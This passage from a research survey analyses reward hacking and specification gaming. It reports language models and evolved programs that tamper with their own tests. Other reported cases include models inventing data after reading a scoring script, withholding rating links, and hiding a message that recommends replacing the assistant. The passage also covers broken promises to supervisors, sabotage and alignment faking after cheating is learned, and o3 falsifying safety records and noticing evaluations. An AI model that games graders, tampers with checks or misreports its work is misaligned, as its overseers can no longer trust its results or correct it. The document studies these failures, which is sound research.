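Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. They call a rise followed by a fall inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

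Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. To avoid the fall, they recommend a softer rule that picks one of n answers at random, giving more weight to answers with higher proxy scores. As the rule becomes stricter, true reward stops improving when its covariance with the proxy score, among the answers the rule returns, reaches zero. This matches the Price equation, in which selection raises the average true value only while that value covaries positively with the proxy. Finding the best setting requires some measurements of true reward, which are often expensive.

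*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with several reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It proposes a more pessimistic way of scoring answers.

### The same decline without a reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It lowers the loss

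−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to an answer, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original. This is much like training a classifier, and the model generates no answers of its own during training.

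In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, performance rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original. With a loose limit on KL divergence, performance often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined most, and the largest hardly declined at all under IPO.

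Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The fit therefore confirms the rise and fall but does not show whether DPO is more like reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline has a different cause here. The preference data cover only a tiny share of possible answers, so many different models can have the same loss. Their simplest example has three possible answers and two comparisons. The first answer beats the second in one comparison and loses to it in the other. The loss is lowest when the model gives these two answers equal probability. It can give each 50%, or it can give each 1% and the remaining 98% to the third answer, which does not appear in the data.

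In another small test, a network learned from a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

With a reward model, the language model reaches bad answers because they score higher than good ones. In the three-answer example, the bad model only ties with the good one, much as running to the end of a CoinRun level tied with seeking the coin. Both failures can produce the same overoptimization curve, so the curve does not identify the cause. The summarization experiments are consistent with ties causing the decline, since the training loss did not closely track the quality of the summaries, but they do not prove it.

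### A geometric explanation

Overoptimization does not require a learned reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) reports it in small environments where the algorithm was given the exact proxy reward and rules, and explains it by the limits on what a policy can do.

Suppose an agent has three hours to divide among two jobs and idling. The proxy gives 2 points per hour for the first job and 1 point per hour for the second, but the designer values only the second, at 1 point per hour. The agent starts out idle and always changes its schedule in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it adds two hours of the first job for every hour of the second. When no idle time is left, its schedule scores 5 proxy points and 1 true point.

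From then on, the agent can raise the proxy only by moving time from the second job to the first. It ends up spending three hours on the first job, which earns 6 proxy points and no true points. True reward rose until the agent had no spare time left, then fell.

In a fixed environment, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat faces. Training that follows the steepest increase in proxy reward moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then turns to run along it. If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises on the first stretch, but it may fall after any later turn. A fall is less likely when the angle is smaller.

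Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in grid-world, random and tree-shaped environments. True reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of them. This figure depends on how they chose the environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but it shows that a proxy can be wrong without causing true reward to fall. They also derived a rule that stops training before true reward can fall, if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is within a known limit.

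### Weights, selection and prompts

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, best-of-n selects among its answers, and prompt optimization revises its prompt. Wahi describes all three in the same terms, building on the Proxy Compression Hypothesis of Wang and colleagues. Each method starts from a base policy and can reach a set of policies within some budget, such as training time, number of samples or prompt length. Ideally, it finds the policy in that set with the highest proxy score. The possible damage depends on which policies the set contains and where the proxy is wrong.

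Wahi illustrates this with five possible outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates outputs that are rare at first. Under best-of-n with this proxy, the average true reward starts at 0.31 and peaks at 0.68 with eight samples, when c is common and e is still rare. It drops to 0.29 by 100 samples and approaches 0.10 as e is selected more and more often. Proxy B overrates the output that is already the most common, so the average true reward under proxy B falls from the start, reaching 0.18 with two samples.

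Wahi also calculated results for formulas that stand in for training the weights and revising the prompt. With proxy A, true reward peaked at 0.67 and fell to 0.40 under the training formula, but ended at 0.60 under the prompting formula, because its limited budget kept it from concentrating on e. With proxy B, the prompting formula brought true reward down to 0.04 with the same budget. The limited budget helped with proxy A, whose flaw was far from the starting point, but not with proxy B, whose flaw was close to it.

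A policy can also move further from its starting point while exploiting the proxy less. Suppose three outputs start out equally likely and all have a true reward of zero, but the proxy gives the second output a score of 1 and the others 0. A policy with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the start and a proxy score of 0.15. A policy with probabilities of 33%, 40% and 27% has a KL divergence of 0.013 and a proxy score of 0.40.

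Distance limits how much the proxy's average error can grow. If the error of a single output can vary by at most W, a KL divergence of D changes the average error by at most W√(D/2). At a divergence of 0.02, this limit is a tenth of W. Above 2, it exceeds W and is uninformative, because the average error can't change by more than W anyway.

These stand-ins leave out the difficulty of searching for a good prompt or training a network. But Wahi also cites a case from real prompt optimization. A revised prompt raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that scored well with the judge, another language model, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects. The model's weights had not changed, so reward hacking does not require changing them.

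### Reinforcement learning against prompt search

Liu and colleagues compared the methods with real language models, giving each method the same number of attempts to find loopholes in 72 simulated systems of rules. Thirty-two were based on real regulations that authorities had later amended. Another 20 were synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those synthetic rules to fictional worlds. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

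| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that updating the weights works better than searching without updates. The results on the historical rules support this, but evolutionary search did slightly better on the synthetic rules, and both evolutionary search and best-of-n did clearly better on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues point out that there is little left to find once a method has discovered a planted loophole, whereas continuing to search real regulations can turn up more. Reinforcement learning also did more than 15 percentage points better on the synthetic and fictional rules when it had trained on the historical ones instead.

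The paper's most striking figure, a 25-fold advantage in score for reinforcement learning, is relative only to repeated prompting and comes from a single environment about social-media engagement. Wahi warns against treating it as a general measure of how much more hacking reinforcement learning produces.

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the model from finding loopholes in three of the historical environments. Penalizing KL divergence from the original model made little difference. Making the model's answers less random reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, but it did so by limiting the variety of strategies the model tried. Best-of-n had found more than half of the historical loopholes without changing the model, so a model kept close to its starting point can still find many loopholes.

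## Programs that interfere with their own tests

Liu and colleagues' language models looked for loopholes in written rules. The software that tests programs written by a model may also have loopholes, and those programs can sometimes access the testing software.

Programs that interfere with their own tests come about in two ways. In program evolution, a language model with fixed weights proposes many versions of a program, then sees and builds on versions selected by score. In reinforcement learning, training uses the score to update the model's weights. Both methods have produced programs that pass their tests without solving the problem.

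### Exploits that a search stumbled on

FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that one of these programs had found where the evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and had changed that answer to make it easier to match. Other programs altered their inputs or returned a kind of output that the scoring code was not written to handle.

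If the evaluator only checked whether two answers matched, a correct program would also have passed, so a program that tampered with the test could at best match its score. But the tampering program would outscore every program that left the test alone and got the answer wrong, and on a hard problem those may be the only other candidates.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for rules that shrink a language model's cache, where the model stores information about the text it has read. One mutation left out the code that limited how many entries to keep. The resulting program kept them all and scored higher than the intended solution could, because a model with its full cache loses no accuracy. Poudel and colleagues then had the evaluator check each output's size before scoring it and reject any that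 broke the rules. The exploit needed no insight, since a random deletion could have produced the same program.

Long searches make such accidents likely. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a newer Google DeepMind system that can write tens of thousands of programs in one run. If one program in 10,000 contains an exploit by accident, a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one such program. Earlier users had seen scores rise because a program returned an unexpected type of output. The team's interface therefore includes an AI critic that checks each experiment for known weaknesses before it starts.

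*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that one exploit can also spread through a search, because a program with an inflated score may become the parent of most later programs. The paper's remedy is to have a separate AI agent inspect each successful program and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents. This inspection is another test, and like Ofria's rule for deleting fast-copying organisms, it doesn't stop the cheats it fails to detect.

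### Misleading descriptions that spread

An AI judge can also be misled. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles and sorts them by which combination of 20 skills they require. One language model writes a puzzle for a chosen combination, and another labels the skills it requires. In preliminary experiments, the writer sometimes produced a simple puzzle but listed the requested skills in its description. The labeller then filed the puzzle under a rare combination of skills that solving it did not require.

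The problem spread because ACES shows the writer old puzzles as examples. A puzzle alone in its cell is chosen every time ACES draws from that cell, while each of 100 equally hard puzzles in a crowded cell has a 1 in 100 chance. Misfiled puzzles therefore appeared too often as examples, and misleading descriptions multiplied. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without reference to the requested skills.

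Dharna and colleagues write that the generator lied to the labeller. A simpler explanation is that the generator mentioned those skills because it had been prompted to include them. ACES never trained the generator, so earlier successes could influence it only through the examples in its prompt.

Pourcel and colleagues also noticed a loophole in how ACES measured difficulty. The system rated puzzles as harder the less often another model solved them, so a puzzle that accepted answers at random, but rarely, would have counted as very hard. ACES generated no such puzzles, although the prompt asked for hard ones.

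Rainbow Teaming, which evolves prompts meant to make a language model give unsafe answers, had a similar problem. According to Dharna and colleagues, some of the prompts caused the classifier that scored the answers to mark safe ones as unsafe. The researchers switched to a judge that makes comparisons, which was harder to fool. Like the other remedies for evolved programs, this did not change the model that writes the proposals.

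### Agents that learned to pass tests

In reinforcement learning, a model that cheats successfully becomes more likely to cheat in similar ways. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models, mainly OpenAI's o3, had gamed realistic software engineering tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites that report and extends the study of such gaming to tasks other than coding.

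The study has eight settings. Two use programming problems, one set easy and one hard. Each problem includes a test that passes only if the output is wrong, so an honest program can't pass every test. In a data-entry task, the file that describes one job is empty, and the model games the task by inventing an answer. In a sales task, the model can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. A customer-service agent can withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. The last two settings are sets of multiple-choice questions in which a wrong answer or a harmful action earns a high score.

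Every frontier model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models to see what training contributes. Each pair consisted of a model and a version of it that had been given reasoning training, including reinforcement learning. The trained version gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases between 32% and 170%, so a model that had gamed 10% of tasks would then game between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

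Part of this increase may be due to greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The coding settings may also be ambiguous, since a model could treat a test as the full definition of what its user wants. But nobody was selecting among thousands of programs here, so whatever produced the exploits was already in the model.

In the data-entry task, telling models to skip anything they could not do lowered the rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Telling models not to use a particular exploit also worked for nearly all models, but a designer has to know the exploit in advance to forbid it.

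### What else a model learns when cheating pays

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment. The reported misbehavior included sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Anthropic's researchers had told the model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment and repeat it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

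Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately made the tests for four models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, vulnerable to three exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. They misbehaved much less consistently outside these tests. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three other tests.

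Cheating may not have caused all of the misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the overall rate of misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning. The documents also did not always lead to cheating. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained, never learned to cheat without hints in the prompt, even with knowledge of the exploits.

Golechha and colleagues found that when training penalized KL divergence from the original model, models could learn to cheat while their written reasoning was still about solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not described this. Without the penalty, models mentioned the cheat more often in their reasoning and misbehaved more in other tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that cheating without mentioning it may be closer to a memorized trick. If so, two models could submit the same program for different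 reasons, and a reader could not reliably tell which reason applied from either the program or the written reasoning.

### A model that can represent its grader

The circuit that picked up radio waves had no part that represented its fitness function, and the pneumonia detector received X-rays but no information about how its answers were scored. A language model can read about tests, graders and training, and can use what it has read when choosing an answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, the boat in *Coast Runners* was not reward-seeking.

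Højmark and colleagues explain in the blog version of their work that reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

To measure reward-seeking, they change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. They make two copies of the model and train each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents state that OpenAI's automated grader rewards a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. For the other copy, the documents reverse the two. With R as the share of programs that have the feature, the gap is

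R(grader f, leadership not f) − R(grader not f, leadership f).

A positive gap means the model favours what the grader wants. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

Documents about only the grader would not be enough, because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Something similar happened in a preliminary experiment, where a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored one style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test.

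They applied the method to four stages of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. They tested three coding styles on 14 sets of tasks, using documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average, models sided with the grader more at the end of the run than at the start, whichever party it opposed. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between how much models sided with each changed comparatively little.

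Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. This table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher for the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task than for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty, by a factor of about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. The first copy's late-stage rate of 87% was close to the model's rate before it had read any of the documents. Most of the late-stage difference therefore came from the second copy, which became far more honest after reading them.

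Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tests until the models learned to cheat by changing the test files. For one coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

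Some doubts remain about the o3 result. The late model mentioned the documents' contents more often, so the increase may only reflect greater use of the documents. The increase persisted when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers that recalled the documents correctly, but on ten of the task sets, at most 1.1% of the early model's answers did so. The word "grader" may also be closer in meaning to programming than "user" is. The researchers have not yet tested this by setting the grader against an official style guide for the programming language. All the evidence about change during training comes from one run of one model.

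### Three causes of the same transcript

A transcript that shows an agent changing the expected answer in its test could have three explanations. The exploit may have appeared by chance in one of many attempts, and someone kept that attempt because it scored well. The agent may have learned the exploit in training and now use it out of habit. Or it may have worked out how the grader operates and chosen the exploit in order to pass. Comparing behavior under different conditions can distinguish these explanations.

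| Change | Lucky exploit | Learned habit | Reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample attempts without selecting by score | Exploit is rare | Exploit is common in familiar tasks | Exploit is common wherever it seems likely to earn reward |
| Alter what the agent believes the grader rewards | No effect | Little effect | Behaviour follows the new belief |
| Give an unfamiliar task with a new loophole | Exploit only by chance | Old trick or no exploit | New exploit, if the agent can find one |

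The program that kept the whole cache looks like a lucky exploit. FunSearch's altered answer is harder to classify, because finding and changing a value in memory is more complicated than leaving out a line. Selection might have built the program from smaller changes. Novikov says the models were very simple and credits their success with cap sets to gradual improvement of the code. Counting how often the same models write such programs without selection would help settle the question.

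Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked at how reasoning time affects gaming in trained agents. More reasoning might reduce gaming if exploits are habits, because the model could reconsider them, but should increase it if exploits come from reasoning. All six models gamed more often with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, and every model had at least one setting where extra effort reduced gaming. Habit and reasoning probably both play a part.

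Written reasoning is useful evidence, but models can leave things out of it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that o3 wrote more and more about grading and oversight during the same training run. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 remarked that the task looked like such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about oversight also increased in a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout, so this kind of reasoning probably did not spread mainly by helping the model cheat. It may also have helped the model earn reward honestly, for example by working out what a task required.

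Reversing the model's beliefs is the most direct test. It gives strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected coding style and promise-keeping in the late o3 model, because a fixed habit would have stayed the same in both copies. It does not show that such beliefs caused any particular case of test tampering. To test that link, researchers could train one copy to believe the grader accepts tampering and another to believe the grader penalizes it, then compare how often they tamper.

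### Whether selection explains the reasoning too

There is a good argument that reward-seeking is a different phenomenon from the earlier failures. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's failure because running to the end of the level then earned less reward than seeking the coin. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward can't be exposed this way, because it scores as well as an honest model wherever the grader is right and higher wherever the grader rewards a mistake.

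Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 for the intended answer on 95% of tasks, but on the other 5% it gives 1 for a cheat and 0 for the intended answer. A model that always gives the intended answer averages 0.95, and a perfect reward-seeker averages 1. The reward-seeker loses its advantage only if it misjudges what the grader rewards, and so misses the reward, on at least 5% of tasks. If the grader were corrected, both models would average 1. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that adding more varied training tasks, the remedy that worked in CoinRun, may fail.

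One reply is that selection on the score also produced the reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to reward more likely, including the thoughts a model writes before it acts. In terms of the Price equation, reasoning about the grader is a trait that can spread when it correlates with reward. OpenAI suggests that extensive training of sufficiently capable models might generally favour such reasoning. The growing gap in o3 fits this account.

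The reply is convincing about where the reasoning comes from, but the resulting models still behave differently from evolved programs. Ofria's organisms needed new mutations and further selection to get past a changed test, whereas a model that represents its grader can adjust the first time it learns of a change. How a model interprets an exploit also seems to matter. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that telling a model during training to use the exploit, a method called "inoculation prompting", can partly prevent cheating from leading to worse behaviour elsewhere. The exploit and its reward are the same with or without the instruction, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

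This also makes it harder to tell whether a remedy has worked. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety records, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of o3's capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

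## What unified accounts predict about stronger optimizers

The released version of o3 had gone through more training than the version from the end of its capabilities training, but it took misaligned actions far less often. Several unified accounts of specification gaming predict that stronger optimizers will exploit a faulty objective more, which suggests the opposite trend. Whether that prediction has failed depends on which account it comes from and on what "stronger" means.

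### Three meanings of "stronger"

"Stronger" can mean more search against a fixed score, such as extra training steps, samples or generations. It can also mean a larger or more capable model. People sometimes also call a learner stronger when it mainly has different biases. Adam, for example, used two informative inputs where plain gradient descent used only one.

Studies often mix these meanings. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines an agent's optimization power as the range of policies it can effectively search. In the paper's experiments, that power depends on model size, training time, and how finely the agent can act and observe. Training the same agent for longer only adds search, whereas a larger network may at the same time learn faster, represent more complicated policies and tend toward different ones. A new commercial language model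 usually differs from its predecessor in all these ways, and its developer has often changed the training score too.

### Pressure on a compressed score

Wang and colleagues propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They attribute it to strong optimization of a compressed score and to the way the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, which can preserve the score's blind spots instead of removing them. As models improve, they expect exploits to escalate from padding and flattery to fabricating reasoning, then to manipulating AI judges, and finally to tampering with tests and tools.

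If an exploit scores higher than the intended solution, more search against the same score should favour the exploit. The prediction about more capable models needs a further assumption, because capability also makes the intended solution easier to produce. Suppose a fabricated proof fools the grader 60% of the time. A weak model that can write a valid proof only 5% of the time scores twelve times as much, on average, by fabricating. A strong model that writes valid proofs 95% of the time scores more by doing so, unless its fabrications now fool the grader more than 95% of the time. The hypothesis gives no general reason to expect exploits to improve faster than intended solutions.

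### A proof that agents neglect what nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to prove that reward hacking is inevitable. They adapt a result from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort toward tasks that are easy to measure. Their argument starts from five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, and N is at least 2.
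- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited budget of effort, B.
- If the agent has T tools that it can combine, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact.

The main theorem uses the first four. Let wᵢ be the value that the designer places on dimension i, and rᵢ the reward that the evaluation gives for it. The agent behaves as if it valued each scored dimension at

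λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

and each unscored dimension at

(1 − λ)wᵢ.

Wang and Huang's alignment gap, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designer's aims. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension. Unscored dimensions have the lowest weight relative to their true value, so the agent gives them less effort than the designer would.

For example, suppose a designer cares equally about whether code is correct and whether it is readable, but scores only correctness. Each has a value of 1 to the designer, correctness has a reward of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights on the two. With λ = 0.5, correctness gets 80% of the effort and readability 20%, and the designer loses about 5% of the value an even split would have produced.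 With λ = 0.9, the split is 99% to 1% and the loss is about 23%. Neglecting readability scores higher than an even split because it frees effort for correctness.

If more training raises λ, this model predicts more neglect as search continues. Quadrupling the budget B, by contrast, doubles the quality of the code in both dimensions and leaves the split unchanged. Even with λ = 0.9, the agent with the larger budget produces 55% more value for the designer than a perfectly aligned agent with the original budget. The theorem therefore predicts a shortfall only relative to an ideal agent of the same ability, and outcomes can still improve as ability grows.

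Wang and Huang add a conjecture to get a decline. They suggest that above some level of capability, further effort on the task brings so little extra reward that the agent does better by making its work harder to evaluate. Just above that level, a more capable agent might produce worse outcomes. They give only a partial argument for the conjecture and say its assumptions are less secure than the axioms.

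### How much the axioms assume

Wang and Huang chose axioms they think no alignment researcher would deny. But the axiom about finite evaluation is stronger than it looks, because in their model, unscored dimensions also earn no reward. The designer's objective is a single number, the sum of wᵢ times the quality in each dimension. A score equal to that number would reward every dimension in the right proportion, and an agent that maximized it would divide its effort ideally.

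They anticipate the objection that one end-to-end score could cover everything. They reply that a single score can guide the agent in only one direction, which leaves every other direction uncontrolled. But one direction is enough if it is the one in which the designer's value rises fastest. The harm comes from a score that leaves something out or weighs it wrongly. Real evaluations probably always do this to some extent, but how much is an empirical question. The same point applies to the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, since compression that keeps outcomes in the right order does no damage.

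The theorem also requires λ to be greater than 0, which does not follow from the axiom that effort responds to evaluation. An agent could respond to evaluation during training and afterwards behave the same whether or not anyone evaluates it. Wang and Huang propose to estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. This agent would have a λ of 0 by that measure, even if training had taught it to write unreadable code everywhere.

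The axiom about tools supports a separate claim that hacking becomes more severe without bound as agents gain tools. Suppose a fifth of tool pairs interact and the designer checks one dimension per tool. The checks can then cover at most 10 of 19 dimensions with 10 tools, and at most 100 of 1,090 with 100 tools. To keep up, the designer would need an evaluation budget that grows with the square of the number of tools.

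Even in Wang and Huang's model, however, lower coverage does not always mean a larger loss. With many equally valuable dimensions, λ at 0.5, and a reward of 1 for each scored dimension, the designer loses about 5% of the achievable value when half the dimensions are scored, 3.5% when a tenth are, and 0.5% when one in a hundred is. The agent neglects unscored dimensions relative to scored ones, but when almost all dimensions are unscored, it again divides most of its effort as the designer would. The claim about tools relies on the assumption that distortion always grows as coverage falls, which the main theorem does not establish.

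Wang and Huang offer a good test of their account. If they are right, giving the same base model more tools should make its work worse on dimensions that nobody evaluates.

### Equally good solutions and missing cases

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) starts from ties between models rather than optimization pressure. It calls a training procedure underspecified when the procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models can behave differently when used outside that domain.

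This differs from the claim that bad data causes the failures. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* lists poorly curated data among the well-known causes of unexpected behaviour, along with training a model on a problem that does not match its eventual use. Even when developers deal with both, behaviour in use can vary from one training run to the next.

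Variation between training runs can help show whether an unintended solution scores higher than the intended one or only ties with it. Suppose researchers train 20 models that differ only in their random starting points. If the unintended solution scores higher and every run can reach it, all 20 models should find it with enough search. If the two solutions tie, some models may learn one and some the other, and they can stay that way however long training lasts. Agreement among the 20 is less informative, because a strong bias toward one solution could also lead them all to it when the two tie.

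On the data account, the failure comes from cases that training left out. This explains why balancing the X-rays helped the pneumonia detector, and why moving the coin in 2% of levels helped the CoinRun agent. The account predicts that adding new cases scored by the same rule should help, while more search over the old cases should not. A larger model should improve only if its other training data included the missing cases. This is quite possible for a language model, because larger ones have usually been trained on more text.

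The accounts therefore make different predictions for each kind of strength.

| Account | More search, same score | More capable model | Different biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | More exploitation where exploits score higher | More exploitation if ability helps exploits more than honest work | Little difference once search is thorough |
| Underdetermination | No fixed direction | No fixed direction | Can decide the outcome |
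| Data | No cure without the missing cases | Improvement if the model knows the missing cases | Matters only while cases are missing |

### More search against the same score

The pressure accounts best predict the effects of this kind of strength. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, more optimization against a fixed reward model eventually made answers worse. Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern without a learned reward. They trained an agent to fly a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. As training continued, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

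Reinforcement learning also seems to make language models exploit tests more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives models tasks that require several tools and leave shortcuts open, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used in the evaluation. Among 13 frontier models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Of two related DeepSeek models given identical tasks, the one developed through reinforcement learning used shortcuts substantially more. This agrees with the results from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' four pairs of models. However, neither comparison measured search on the test tasks themselves, so they show a tendency that the models carried over from earlier training.

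### Larger and more capable models

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of between 100 and 10,000. They wrote nine faulty rewards across four simulations: road traffic, government policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and *Riverraid*. As networks grew, the true reward fell with five of the nine faulty rewards. In four of those five cases it fell suddenly, and the agents' behaviour changed in kind. They call these sudden changes phase transitions.

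In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't have to slow down. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows all 21 to 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If the ramp car stays where it is and never completes its journey, while the others travel at 30, the average is 28.6.

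Here the exploit outscored the intended behaviour, as the pressure accounts require. It is less clear why network size mattered, because keeping a car still hardly seems to need a large network. The larger networks may have been better at finding that policy in training, and if so, size acted as another form of search in this experiment.

Whether true reward fell also depended on the type of error in the proxy. It fell in four of the five cases where the proxy measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road, and in only one of the four where the proxy measured the right things but weighted them badly. In one *Riverraid* task, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points from checkpoints, which raised both rewards. Some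 agents, however, earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

Two of the study's other results fit the pressure accounts poorly. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. When they gave the pandemic agent better information about infections, the proxy reward was again similar and the true reward fell slightly. The proxy reward should have risen if higher-scoring behaviour were displacing the intended behaviour. Noise may have hidden small gains, but the results look more like a choice between policies with nearly equal proxy scores.

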